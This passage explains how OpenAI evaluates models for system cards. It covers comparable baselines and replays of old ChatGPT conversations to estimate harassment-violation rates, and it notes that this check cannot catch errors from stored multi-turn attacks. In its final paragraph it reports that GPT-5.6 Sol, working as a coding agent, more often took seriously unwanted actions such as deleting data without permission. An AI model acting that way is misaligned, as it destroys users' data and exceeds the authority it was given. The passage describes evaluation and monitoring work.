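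OpenAI warns against comparing scores across system cards because its policies, automated graders and test sets change. Each card instead includes results for older models that are meant to be comparable with the new model's, so readers don't mistake a change in how models are evaluated for a change in the model.

### Old conversations continued by a new model

OpenAI also uses old conversations to predict how a new model will behave after release. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a sample of real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply from each and had the new model replace it. An automated grader then counted the replies that broke the rules. From these counts, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy.

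To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last replies in its own conversations and compared the estimated rates with the real ones. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. But GPT-5.5 was continuing conversations it had helped write, so the check can't detect the errors that matter for a stored multi-turn attack, which arise when GPT-5.6 continues a conversation containing an older model's replies.

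For coding agents, OpenAI partly avoided this problem by also including work that employees had begun with a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then continued the same mixture of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that were seriously unwanted, such as deleting data without permission, and OpenAI saw similar-sized increases when it monitored real use inside the company.
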